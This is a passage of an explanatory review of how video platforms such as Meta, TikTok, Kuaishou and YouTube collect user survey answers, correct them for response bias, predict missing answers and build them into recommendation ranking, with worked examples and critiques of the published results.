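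In *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of intention to return, Meta surveyed people about videos picked at random, whether they had watched, liked or skipped them. The survey covered the screen immediately after the video. This method includes the rejected videos that Kuaishou's rule misses, but some answers are based on a second or two of viewing. Meta put a playable thumbnail above the question so that people could check what they were rating, but people who had just skipped a video had little reason to play it again. The survey also interrupted the feed, which Kuaishou's survey does not do.

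Neither rule gives people time to reconsider. Bakhshi and colleagues correctly argue that asking immediately reduces memory errors, but it also reaches people before they have had time to regret anything. YouTube's 2017 survey asked about a video from the past week, which gave people that time but relied on their memory. This work includes no published comparison of people's answers to the same question about the same video immediately and a day later, so it is unclear how often their answers would change.

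### Meta's intention-to-return question

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta wanted a survey question that would predict whether people come back. Drawing on a theory in psychology that intentions strongly predict behaviour, they asked people how likely or unlikely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They call the answer "retentive relevance". To check that people understood the question, they first interviewed eight Americans for about half an hour each. Seven consistently told it apart from questions about interests and about time well spent.

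Three surveys ran in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025 on the video feed of a large social media platform. They drew 63,708 answers about returning, 76,263 about whether the video was worth the person's time, and 58,872 about whether it matched the person's interests. The answers were weighted to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't.

They then averaged each person's answers within each type of content and compared the averages. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest matching, so the three questions overlap but are not interchangeable. Answers about returning were closer to "worth your time" (0.69) than to interest matching (0.55) for content such as motivation, learning and do-it-yourself, but closer to interest matching (0.65) than to "worth your time" (0.51) for celebrities, technology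 and fashion. The researchers ran the surveys separately and do not explain how many people answered more than one, which matters because the correlations compare people's answers to different questions. Their October 2025 preprint also gave margins of error that did not contain the estimates, which the published version corrects.

The main test was whether a person's survey answer helped predict if they would return the next day. Returning meant watching more than a minimal number of videos, so opening the app by accident did not count. The baseline model, built from many small decision trees, used the person's activity over the past 28 days and on the same day, their interactions with the video, the video's topic, and facts such as their age group. The researchers then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

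Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. It depends partly on how many people return, so the researchers also reported AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Survey answer added | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, people with little history | AUC, people with little history |
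|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Intention to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Interest matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Adding answers about the intention to return reduced the share of wrong predictions from 22% to 17%. The other two questions brought no significant improvement. Bakhshi and colleagues say the gains were larger for people with little history on the platform, which is true for AUC but not for accuracy. For those people, a "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

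To use the question in ranking, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict the answer for any person and video. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's their weights, b a constant, and σ the S-shaped function that does the conversion. The inputs include the platform's existing predictions of likes and other actions, facts about the video, and signs of negative feedback. "Likely" and "very likely" count as positive answers, and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative.

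The probability then adjusts the video's existing score:

- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed amount α.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.5, both invented values. Videos with p = 0.80 and p = 0.95 both gain 0.05, and one with p = 0.60 neither gains nor loses. A video with p = 0.35 loses 0.015, and one with p = 0.10 loses 0.14. Every video above the boost threshold gets the same boost, while the penalty grows as p falls.

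The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would get a positive answer. For the lower threshold they accepted 60% precision, so about 40% of the videos below it would not get a negative answer. The sliding penalty limits the harm from these errors, because a video just below the threshold loses very little.

### What the live test adds

Bakhshi and colleagues ran a 14-day A/B test of the adjusted ranking. Sessions per user rose by 0.030 (± 0.026), the rate of likes rose by 0.169 (± 0.100) and the rate of skips fell by 0.188 (± 0.085). Reported content fell by 1.36 (± 0.11) and "not interested" feedback by 2.6 (± 1.3). Parentheses show 95% margins of error.

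The units of these figures are unclear. The heading of the results column labels them as percentage changes, but the note underneath describes them as percentage-point differences. This can make a large difference. If 5% of views had gone to reported content, a fall of 1.36% would leave 4.93%, while a fall of 1.36 percentage points would leave 3.64%. Sessions per user is an average count, which can't change by percentage points, so the whole column more likely shows percentage changes.

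On that reading, the new ranking produced about 3 extra sessions for every 10,000, with a margin of error from fewer than 1 to nearly 6. If the ranking had no effect on sessions, a result this far from zero would come up by chance about once in 40 tests. The researchers present only the statistically significant changes, so it is unclear how many other measures they looked at. The falls in reports and negative feedback are much larger relative to their margins of error, so the evidence that people got fewer videos they objected to is stronger than the evidence that they came back more. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that this kind of ranking can resolve the trade-off between growth and responsibility, but they have very little evidence of growth.

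A person's stated intention to return may also reflect habit. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier work showing that people return out of habit or compulsion, or for lack of alternatives. Someone who opens the app every morning on the bus can truthfully answer "very likely" after any video. The baseline model already had 28 days of activity, which would capture much of such a habit. The question improved AUC the most for people with little history, about whom the model had less data. The answer could therefore be revealing a habit the platform hasn't yet seen, though the result also fits the researchers' view that it reveals the value of the video.

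The two explanations have different consequences for ranking. The prediction test concerns which people return, but a ranking formula has to choose between videos for one person. If the commuter's predicted answer is 0.8 for every video, every video gets the same boost and the order doesn't change. A question could therefore predict very well who returns without helping to decide what to show them. Asking the same people after several different videos, and measuring how much each person's answers vary, would show how far this is true. Bakhshi and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

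The interest-matching question did not significantly improve predictions of next-day return, yet Meta reports that retention improved when it added a model trained on that question to the ranking of Facebook Reels. Both results can hold if the answers are little help in predicting who will come back but do help to pick better videos. The prediction test therefore cannot settle which question a platform should use. Settling that would take a live test with a separate group for each question, and Bakhshi and colleagues tested only their own question against the existing ranking.

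Even if the answers vary from video to video, some of the variation may come from pull, as described in the previous section. People can expect to return for more of something that hooks them and still wish they wouldn't. The fall in negative feedback is some evidence against this, though people rarely report a video for being hard to stop watching.

The published paper limits its claims to next-day return and a 14-day test, and states that the results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects". The preprint lacked this caveat, and its abstract described the question as "capturing longer term user intentions". Both versions have the subtitle *Capturing Long-Term User Value in Recommendation Systems*. A two-week test may miss later gains or losses. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first but later showed a gain, and a small early gain could similarly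 fade.

### Choosing a question by its results

Bakhshi and colleagues first chose the outcome they wanted to predict, then designed their question to predict it. Other companies seem to have worked similarly. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers correlated with their existing measures of quality. TikTok's staff say that the share of "like" answers in its survey correlates strongly with the number of daily users, and that complaints in the survey correlate strongly with the company's own safety monitoring.

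Cunningham and colleagues also pass on a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The evidence for this is thin, since they cite only a 2023 text by Cunningham and give no figures. But an internal Facebook document from 2020 does describe the question as a way to support models that demote posts, in order to reduce unwanted negative experiences. Another from that year reports that posts with very high reach were rated "good for the world" less often than average, and "bad for the world" more often. The question thus measured something that popularity did not, which gave Facebook a reason to use it.

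Testing a survey question against an outcome is normal practice. A question whose answers correlate with nothing else may be confusing people. Survey answers can also extend a measure the company already trusts, for example to posts that fact-checkers never reach.

The problem starts when a company uses the answers as independent support for its decisions. Suppose it tries ten wordings and keeps the one whose answers agree best with its misinformation classifier. That choice partly produces the agreement, so the agreement cannot show that the classifier was right. The company could still truthfully tell the public that its users consider the demoted posts bad for the world. Cunningham and colleagues say that a platform can look for "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Some of the discarded wordings might have supported different demotions, and outsiders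 would never hear about them.

Keeping only the survey questions that predict return visits would also discard answers that could reveal when people's behaviour gives a misleading picture of what they value. "Worth your time" did not help to predict who would return the next day, so a company that wants return visits could reasonably drop it. But the question could have identified people who say that a video wasn't worth their time and come back the next day anyway. A platform could guard against losing such answers by deciding what a question is for before looking at its correlations, and by publishing the wordings it tried and rejected.

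## Correcting for who answers and predicting the missing answers

Few people answer a platform's survey, whatever question it asks. Li and colleagues report fewer than one answer for every 10,000 video views on Kuaishou, so someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer, on average, at most about once every 100 days. Yu and colleagues also report fewer than one label (an answer used to train a model) for every 10,000 views on TikTok. TikTok keeps surveys rare to avoid disrupting people's viewing, and shows each person only one within a short period.

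The scarcity of survey answers leaves engineers with two problems. The people who answer differ from the people who don't, which distorts the results. A ranking formula also needs a score for every video the service might show someone, but that person may have answered a question about only one or two videos all year.

### How inverse propensity weighting works

In this invented example, a platform asks 2,000 people whether they were satisfied with a video they just watched. Half are fans who open the service every day, and half are casual viewers. Among the fans, 4% answer, and 90% of those say they were satisfied. Among the casual viewers, 1% answer, and 50% of those say they were satisfied.

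| | Asked | Answers | Satisfied | Weight per answer | Weighted answers | Weighted satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 1,000 | 40 | 36 | 25 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Casual viewers | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 50 | 41 | | 2,000 | 1,400 |

The raw satisfaction rate is 41 out of 50, or 82%. It is too high because fans make up half of the people asked but give 80% of the answers. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by weighting each answer by one divided by the propensity, the estimated chance that the person will answer. A fan's answer counts 1/0.04 = 25 times and a casual viewer's counts 1/0.01 = 100 times. The weighted rate is 1,400 out of 2,000, or 70%, the average of the fans' 90% and the casual viewers' 50%.

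Engineers apply the same weights when they train a satisfaction model. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total error on the answers it has. When 80% of the answers come from fans, errors about fans add much more to that total than equally large errors about casual viewers, so the model fits fans better. Multiplying each error by the answer's weight corrects this imbalance. A model that could tell the two groups apart perfectly and had plenty of data on both could learn 90% for fans and 50% for casual viewers without weights. Weighting helps most when there are few answers and the model is too small to fit both groups well.

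The correction covers only differences captured by the model's features, which are the recorded facts it uses, such as how often someone opens the app. Suppose that satisfied casual viewers are three times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, and that only 250 of the 1,000 casual viewers are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied and about 0.67% of the dissatisfied answer, the platform still gets five answers from each group. The data and weights are the same as before, so the corrected rate is still 70%, but the true rate is 57.5%. The platform couldn't detect this error from the survey answers alone.

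Weighting also makes estimates less stable. In the table, if one casual viewer had said "satisfied" instead of "dissatisfied", the raw rate would have risen by two points and the weighted rate by five. By a standard formula, the 50 weighted answers are about as informative as 32 unweighted ones. Engineers usually respond by capping the weights. A cap of 50 would bring the estimate to about 77%, which is steadier but only partly corrects the bias.

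### Google's response-rate model

Economists and survey statisticians used this kind of weighting long before recommender systems existed. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), all then at Google, believed their paper *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* was the first to use it to correct satisfaction surveys for response rates. They do not name the platform they studied, whose users answered about 2% of the surveys they saw. When they grouped surveys by the score people gave, the groups with higher scores also had higher response rates, so a model trained on the raw answers would overestimate satisfaction.

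Their satisfaction model uses features of the person (such as favourite topics and length of history), the item (such as topic, age and popularity) and the context (such as device and time of day). It converts each feature into a list of numbers, passes these through several layers of a neural network, and outputs a predicted survey answer. Because the inputs exist for every person and item, the model can predict answers even where no survey question was asked.

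The researchers added a second output, or head, that predicts whether the person will answer the survey. Both heads share the first part of the network, which converts the features into numbers, and then each has its own layers. The satisfaction head trains only on answered surveys, while the response head trains on answered and ignored ones. Training weights the satisfaction head's error by the inverse of the response head's prediction.

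If only 2% of surveys are answered, a response head can be right 98% of the time by always predicting "no answer", so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore discarded most of the ignored surveys so that answered and ignored ones were equally common, then converted the predictions back to the real proportions. In this example, the conversion divides the odds by 49, so a prediction of 50% on the balanced data becomes 2%, and 80% becomes about 7.5%. Training on balanced data was faster and gave more accurate predictions.

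Christakopoulou and colleagues also capped the weights, so that nobody counted for more than a person at the 25th percentile of predicted response rates. The cap keeps training stable, but the quarter of cases least likely to produce an answer, where the correction matters most, still count for too little. They acknowledge that the capped estimate is no longer fully unbiased.

In a test on stored data, the weighted model made smaller errors than the unweighted one on people unlikely to answer, and did no worse on people likely to answer. But the test could compare predictions only with answers people had given. Among people with a 1% chance of replying, the one in 100 who replies may differ from the 99 who don't, and the test would not detect the difference.

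The live A/B test avoids part of this problem because it measures what happened to users when the platform used the predictions in its ranking. Engagement that the platform classed as unsatisfying fell significantly overall. It fell most in groups with low response rates and rose slightly in the group that answered most often (2.6% to 4.8% of surveys). A correction for under-represented people should produce this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers sorted users into buckets at random and then grouped the buckets by response rate, so some of the difference in response rates between groups must be due to chance. They also don't explain how the platform decides that engagement is unsatisfying.

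### TikTok's survey model

Yu and colleagues describe the most detailed public example of a system built on these ideas. A single network handles both of TikTok's surveys, on satisfaction and suitability, with a separate head for each answer the company wants to predict. For example, one head estimates the chance that a person would choose "I don't like it", and another the chance that they would tick "sexually suggestive". For the suitability survey, a ticked reason counts as a positive example for that reason's head and an unticked one as a negative example.

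All the heads share a body of three layers that takes in general descriptions of the viewer, the video and its author. Other parts of the network take in the identities of the viewer, video and author directly, so the model can learn patterns specific to one viewer or one author. Each head then has three small layers of its own. Sharing the body is useful when labels are scarce, because an answer about violent content also helps train the shared layers that the satisfaction head uses.

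A separate survey-submit model estimates the chance that a person will answer. It has a head for each type of survey, because someone who answers a question about liking a video may ignore one about sexual content. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the person has answered. The main model's training weights each answer by the inverse of this estimated chance.

The table compares the model with and without this weighting. AUC again measures how well the model separates positive from negative examples. Calibration error is how far the average prediction lies above or below the actual rate.

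| Head | AUC, unweighted | AUC, weighted | Calibration error, unweighted | Calibration error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.742 | 0.766 | +6.2% | −5.0% |
| Sexual content | 0.753 | 0.781 | +14.7% | +2.3% |
| Inappropriate content | 0.785 | 0.796 | +8.1% | −3.1% |

Weighting improved the model's ranking of videos on all three heads. The satisfaction head's calibration hardly improved, because the model went from slightly overpredicting dislike to slightly underpredicting it. Among the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of an answer, the satisfaction head's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.855. That is a very large gain, but it probably rests on few answers, and Yu and colleagues give no margins of error.

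In an A/B test of the weighted model, the share of survey answers that flagged a video as sexual fell by 1.44%, and the share that flagged one as inappropriate fell by 3.53%. When the researchers also weighted each answer in the test results by the inverse of the survey-submit model's prediction, the sexual-content rate fell by 3.9%. They treat this larger fall as validation of the method, but it is weak validation because the same model supplied the weights for both training and measurement. If the model's estimates of who answers are wrong, both will be wrong in the same direction.

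### Teaching a model with predicted answers

Weighting makes better use of existing answers but doesn't add any, so TikTok's engineers used distillation, in which one model (the teacher) produces labels that train another (the student).

The teacher learns from real survey answers. Besides the usual features, it receives what the person did after the video appeared, such as liking, sharing, disliking or reporting it. This raises the AUC of its predictions by 1.6% to 1.8%, depending on the head. But the teacher cannot rank videos for a live feed, because ranking happens before the person sees them.

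The teacher instead predicts how each person would have answered for every video view that carried no survey. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. The engineers keep the clearly high and clearly low ones and discard those in the uncertain middle range. The student then trains on the remaining pseudo-labels together with the real answers, which get an adjustable extra weight. The student has the same structure as the teacher but receives only information available before the video is shown, so it can score candidates in real time.

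Suppose a person watches a prank video and then reports it. The teacher might predict a 95% chance that the person would answer "inappropriate". The student never receives the report as an input. Over millions of such views, it learns that similar viewers watching similar videos tend to get high labels from the teacher. It can then predict a high chance of that answer for a similar video the person hasn't seen yet.

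To check the student on views without surveys, Yu and colleagues tested whether its satisfaction scores distinguished videos that a person had liked, shared or saved from the person's other videos, and whether its scores for sexual and inappropriate content distinguished videos that the person had disliked or reported. Distillation raised the average per-person AUC from 0.762 to 0.775 for satisfaction and from 0.658 to 0.681 for inappropriate content. Adding the response weights raised both slightly further. The test partly favours distillation because the teacher based its labels on likes and reports, the student learned to imitate those labels, and the researchers then graded the student on likes and reports.

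The live results are more convincing. In TikTok's A/B test of the distilled model, the dislike rate fell by 2.27% and the report rate by 1.47%. The researchers also found that the improvements raised retention by 0.01% in long-term "reversal" experiments. After the company launched the full system, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. Yu and colleagues describe these as changes in the months after the launch and mention no comparison group, so other changes to the app could have contributed. The similar falls in the A/B test make it likely that the model caused much of the decline.

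A fall in reports and dislikes means that people saw fewer videos they objected to, which is mainly what the heads are designed to achieve. It is weaker evidence of whether people liked the rest. Yu and colleagues also note that some people answer surveys at random, a problem that weighting cannot remove.

### Building on models of behaviour

TikTok trained a substantial network on its survey answers and pseudo-labels. Meta instead trained a much smaller model, which it calls the User True Interest Survey model, that takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. The main model has already learned from enormous amounts of behaviour to predict likes, shares, watch time and other actions for every candidate video. The small model learns to combine these predictions into the probability that a person would say a video matches their interests. Meta also added features for the person's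 behaviour, the video's content and signs of interest, and weighted the answers to correct for differences in who was asked and who replied.

The layer needs few labels because it has few weights to learn. The main model's predictions already reflect who likes cooking videos, for example, so the layer mostly has to learn how well a predicted like or a predicted full viewing indicates whether a video suits someone.

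Meta compared the model with the older rules it had used to infer people's interests.

| | Older rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of true matches found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all videos classified correctly) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Correlation with the answers, calculated from the rows above | 0.14 | 0.41 |

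The older rules were a weak baseline, and they are not the same as watch time or engagement. Only about 39% of the surveyed videos were true matches, so a rule that labeled every video a mismatch would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the older rules. The survey model is clearly better than that, but Meta's post does not compare it with the main ranking model's own engagement score.

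Meta then tested the model in live ranking with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports more niche content, less generic popular content and better retention, though it gives no figure for retention. The change in ratings is the most useful result for judging the method because it comes from people's answers after the change, not from the model's predictions.

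Meta's post does not give margins of error, the length of the experiment or a definition of "total user engagement". A rise of 5.2% would be extraordinary if it meant time spent. Kuaishou, which also runs a feed of short videos, counts a 0.1% rise in watch time as a significant improvement. Meta's measure may instead count actions such as likes and shares, which can change much more.

The Kuaishou benchmark comes from *SAQRec*, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), who also started from a model of behaviour. They took the numerical descriptions of people and videos that an existing recommendation model had learned, kept these fixed, and trained a satisfaction model on them with capped inverse propensity weights. They then used the satisfaction model's predictions as pseudo-labels for a larger model that predicts both clicks and satisfaction. They compare the satisfaction model to a reward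 model for a language model.

Zhang and colleagues' results give little evidence about satisfaction itself. In tests on stored data, they measured how often the system ranked the next video a person clicked above 99 random ones. It did so 36.4% of the time, compared with 35.2% when they trained the satisfaction model without the weights. The weights therefore helped to predict clicks, but the researchers used surveys because people click on videos that don't satisfy them. In a seven-day A/B test on Kuaishou, average watch time per user rose by 0.124% and the ratio of positive to negative feedback by 0.333%. The researchers do not report whether satisfaction answers improved in that test.

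### How accurate the predictions are

All of these systems depend on the predicted answers being close to the answers people would give. In the workshop write-up by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform reported that its models' predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with actual survey answers, and that better results are possible in certain cases. This figure comes from a single unnamed company, but few platforms have published a comparable one.

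Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear prediction from the other explains. If the correlation between predicted and actual answers is 0.2, the predictions explain 4% of the variation in the answers. The other 96% comes from things the model doesn't capture and from noise in the answers.

A weak prediction can still be useful for choosing among many videos. Suppose that satisfaction and the model's score are both normally distributed, meaning that they follow the familiar bell curve, and that a platform picks the video with the highest score from ten candidates. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the picked video's score is that far above the average score. Only a fraction of this carries over to satisfaction, and the fraction equals the correlation:

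expected gain in satisfaction = correlation × 1.54 = 0.2 × 1.54 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations

| Correlation between score and satisfaction | Variation explained | Gain from the best of 10 | Gain from the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.41 | 17% | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| 1 (perfect) | 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 |

The gains are in standard deviations. If people would be satisfied with 70% of the candidates, picking at random would satisfy them 70% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of ten candidates would satisfy them about 80% of the time if the score had a correlation of 0.2 with satisfaction, and almost always if the correlation were perfect. Ten more satisfying viewings in every hundred would be a real improvement for a service that people use every day, but 20 in every hundred would still disappoint.

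The middle row uses the correlation implied by Meta's figures. That correlation is only roughly comparable to 0.2, because Meta's number is for yes-or-no predictions of yes-or-no answers to a different question, but it suggests that a correlation above 0.2 is possible.

Noisy answers make the models look less accurate than they are. If a person would give a different answer to the same question an hour later, even an ideal model could not predict both. Suppose half of the variation in answers reflects a stable judgement and half is noise. A correlation of 0.2 with the answers would then mean a correlation of 0.2/√0.5, or about 0.28, with the judgement. The actual share of noise is unknown, because platforms rarely ask the same person the same question twice.

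Differences between people have the opposite effect, making the models look better than they are. In the invented example of fans and casual viewers, suppose a model can only tell the two groups apart, so it predicts 90% for every fan and 50% for every casual viewer. Across everyone, its predictions would have a correlation of about 0.44 with people's true answers, more than twice the workshop figure. But it would not help rank videos for any one person because, like the commuter's answer in the previous section, its prediction would be the same for every video.

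The correlation of 0.2 may come partly from knowing who is easily pleased. If so, picking the best of ten videos for one person would gain less than 0.31. A platform could avoid this problem by measuring accuracy within each person, but someone who answers one survey in three months provides nothing to compare. Yu and colleagues therefore used likes and reports for their test within each person.

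The candidates also aren't a random sample, because before a satisfaction score applies, earlier stages of the system remove most of the videos the person would obviously dislike. The remaining videos are more alike, which usually makes them harder to tell apart.

Several platforms at the workshop also found that the same model's accuracy varied by subject, such as cats or politics, and by user. They thought they might need to collect extra answers where the model is weak. An average accuracy figure could hide poor predictions on the topics where the correction is most needed. Politics was the subject on which the Twitter audit found people less happy with the ranking's choices, and a person's reaction to a political post may depend on its argument as well as its topic.

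### Whether a model fed on engagement predictions can correct them

If engagement signals are biased, Meta's satisfaction model might inherit the bias because it takes engagement predictions as inputs. Whether it does depends on where the error lies.

A model of this kind can fix errors in how the ranking formula combines its predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has an 80% chance of finishing a prank clip and a 2% chance of liking it, while for a cooking lesson the chances are 60% and 6%. A formula that gives finishing a weight of 1 and liking a weight of 2 scores the clip at 0.84 and the lesson at 0.72, so the clip ranks higher. Now suppose that liking is a much better sign of satisfaction than finishing in the survey answers, and training on them produces weights of 0.5 and 6. With the same predictions, the clip scores 0.52 and the lesson 0.66, so the lesson ranks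 higher.

The same model cannot fix an error that all of its inputs share. Suppose a second cooking lesson has the same predicted chances of being finished and being liked, but its recipe doesn't work, which people discover when they try it the next evening. Any model that uses only those predictions gives the two lessons identical scores, however many survey answers it trains on. To separate them, it needs information from outside the engagement predictions, such as facts about the video's content or complaints from people who tried the recipe. Meta's extra features may supply some of this. Bakhshi and colleagues, whose intention-to-return model has a similar mix of inputs, found that the survey answers shared little information with any single engagement signal.

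Behaviour is still informative on average, as Kuaishou's survey answers showed, and a satisfaction model can learn much from it. But the survey is meant to find the exceptions that need correcting, which are the videos that people watch and like and then wish they hadn't.

TikTok's pseudo-labels have the same problem. When someone watches a whole video about gambling, likes it and later regrets it, the teacher will probably label the view as satisfied because of the like. The student is then trained on that label as if it were a real answer. Real answers that point the other way exist for fewer than one view in 10,000, so the pseudo-labels can far outnumber them, and the outcome depends heavily on how much extra weight the engineers give to the real ones. Li and colleagues had a related worry at Kuaishou and gave survey answers their own parameters in the ranking model, so that behavioural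 data would not overwhelm them.

Meta's live test is the best evidence that such a model can still do some correcting. Low ratings from real viewers fell by 6.84% after the company added a model built largely on its own engagement predictions, so those predictions and the added features must have contained information about people's interests that the old ranking wasn't using well. But engagement also rose, so the result is evidence that the model matched people with videos better, which improves both measures. It is weaker evidence about cases where engagement and satisfaction conflict.

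Comparing satisfaction models with plain engagement scores would help settle how much the surveys add. Meta's post compares its model only with the older rules, and Yu and colleagues compare how well theirs predicts answers only with versions of the same model that lack their corrections. A satisfaction model with a correlation of 0.2 with survey answers would add very little if the existing engagement score already reached 0.18, but it would add most of the ranking's information about satisfaction if the engagement score reached only 0.05. Platforms could also survey people about pairs of videos with nearly identical engagement predictions. Consistent differences between the answers would show what those predictions miss and which other features the model needs.

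## Adding predicted satisfaction to the ranking

A predicted survey answer affects what people see only if engineers build it into the recommender, and companies have published three ways of doing this. YouTube's engineers combined the predicted answer with predicted engagement in the ranking formula. A Google team used it as a reward for a recommender that learns from the results of past recommendations. Kuaishou trained its ranking model directly on survey answers, so the model's ordinary score already reflects them.

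### A weighted term in the ranking formula

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that ranks the videos YouTube suggests to someone who is already watching one. Earlier stages supply a few hundred candidates, such as videos on the same topic or ones that people often watch with the current video. For each candidate, the ranking model predicts several behaviors, which the engineers divide into engagement objectives, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction objectives, such as likes, dismissals and ratings of the recommendation. Likes and dismissals are engagement signals too, so the ratings are the main new information in the satisfaction group.

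When one network predicts both clicks and ratings, the predictions usually share its lower layers. Clicks and ratings may have little in common, so adjusting those layers to predict clicks can make them worse at predicting ratings. YouTube's engineers added several smaller networks, called experts, which all receive the same information. Each prediction uses a weighted average of the experts' outputs, with its own set of weights, called a gate, that add up to one. For example, the click prediction might give one expert 70% of the weight, while the rating prediction gives another 80%. After training, the satisfaction predictions relied heavily on a few of the experts.

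People also tend to click on videos near the top of a list partly because of their position. A small side network learns how much position contributes to clicks on each type of device, and YouTube leaves position out when it scores new candidates. In a live test, this raised engagement by 0.24%.

The system multiplies the predictions together, with a weight on each, instead of adding them up as X does. The paper does not give the formula, but a standard weighted product raises each prediction to the power of its weight. With one prediction of each kind, and a weight w on satisfaction, it would be:

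score = predicted minutes watched × (predicted chance of a high rating)^w

The table shows how the scores of three videos change as w rises. The predictions are invented.

| Video | Minutes | Chance of high rating | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feud | 10 | 0.4 | 10.00 | 6.32 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| Match highlights | 8 | 0.6 | 8.00 | 6.20 | 4.80 | 2.88 |
| Cooking lesson | 5 | 0.9 | 5.00 | 4.74 | 4.50 | 4.05 |

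The feud ranks first when w, the weight on satisfaction, is 0, and narrowly leads at 0.5. The highlights lead at 1 and the cooking lesson at 2. Replacing the feud with the cooking lesson at the top raises the chance of a high rating from 40% to 90% and halves the predicted watching time. The order is very sensitive to w in some ranges and not in others. The feud drops from first to last as w rises from about 0.55 to 0.86, but doubling w from 2 to 4 doesn't change the order.

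A lot of watching can also make up for almost no satisfaction more easily in a sum than in a product. Suppose a fourth video has 40 predicted minutes and a 5% chance of a high rating. With w at 1, the product is 2, which ranks the video last. Adding the minutes to ten times the chance of a high rating would instead give it 40.5, far above the other three, which would tie at 14.

In live tests on YouTube, Kumthekar and colleagues compared their design with a small conventional shared network. A larger shared network raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.10% and survey ratings by 1.89% over the small one. Their design with eight experts, which needed the same amount of computation as the larger network, raised them by 0.45% and 3.07%. All the versions included the satisfaction predictions, so the tests show that better predictions help but not how much the satisfaction terms contributed.

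Internal Facebook documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues give more direct evidence. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook's ranking also included a model that predicted dislike, partly from people's taps on the X in the corner of a post. According to a 2022 analysis, the model improved the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and cut inflammatory viral content by 8% to 10%.

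When predicted satisfaction is a separate term in the ranking formula, engineers can change its weight without retraining a model and use different weights for different subjects. In 2021, for example, Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares. Meta's boosts and penalties for intention to return, and its User True Interest Survey model, are later variants of the same approach. The main limitation is that a ranking formula can only reorder the candidates that earlier stages have found. If those stages choose by predicted engagement alone, a video that people would value but rarely click on may never get a score.

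### Predicted satisfaction as a reward

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues worked on one of these earlier stages in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021), a revised version of which appeared in 2025 as *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*. They changed one of the models that supply candidates on a large commercial platform, which they do not name. The model uses reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns which items to recommend from a numerical reward that follows each recommendation. That reward had previously measured only engagement.

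The training method, called REINFORCE, makes past recommendations more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Later rewards count too, but each one counts a little less than the one before:

total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward from one recommendation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, so an item can get credit for what the person watches afterwards. The system learns from records of what older versions recommended, so the researchers weight each example by how much more or less likely the new version is to make the same recommendation. This is the same idea as inverse propensity weighting, applied to the system's choices instead of people's answers.

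The researchers then multiplied the engagement reward by predicted satisfaction:

reward = engagement reward × predicted satisfaction

Suppose the engagement reward is minutes watched. Two ten-minute viewings would each receive a reward of 10 under the old system. If their predicted satisfaction is 0.9 and 0.6, they would receive 9 and 6 under the new one.

The predictions come from a satisfaction model called an imputation network. It takes the recommender's numerical descriptions of the person and the item, passes them through a few layers of its own, and outputs the probability that the person would give four or five stars. Like Meta's small survey model, it can be trained on few survey answers because it builds on what a larger model has learned from behaviour.

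The two networks train at the same time. Normally, an error signal called a gradient travels back through a network and adjusts every weight that contributed to the error. The researchers blocked the gradient from survey errors before it reached the shared descriptions, so that a small number of answers couldn't disturb what the recommender had learned from behaviour. They trained the recommender on engagement alone at first, and added predicted satisfaction only once the imputation network had learned to predict it well.

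In an analysis of more than two million viewings with survey answers, people who finished more of an item tended to rate it higher. But people who had finished the same share gave quite different ratings, so engagement alone was not enough. Most ratings were high, so a model could be right most of the time by predicting that everyone was satisfied. The researchers got the best predictions when they gave low ratings three or five times as much weight in training.

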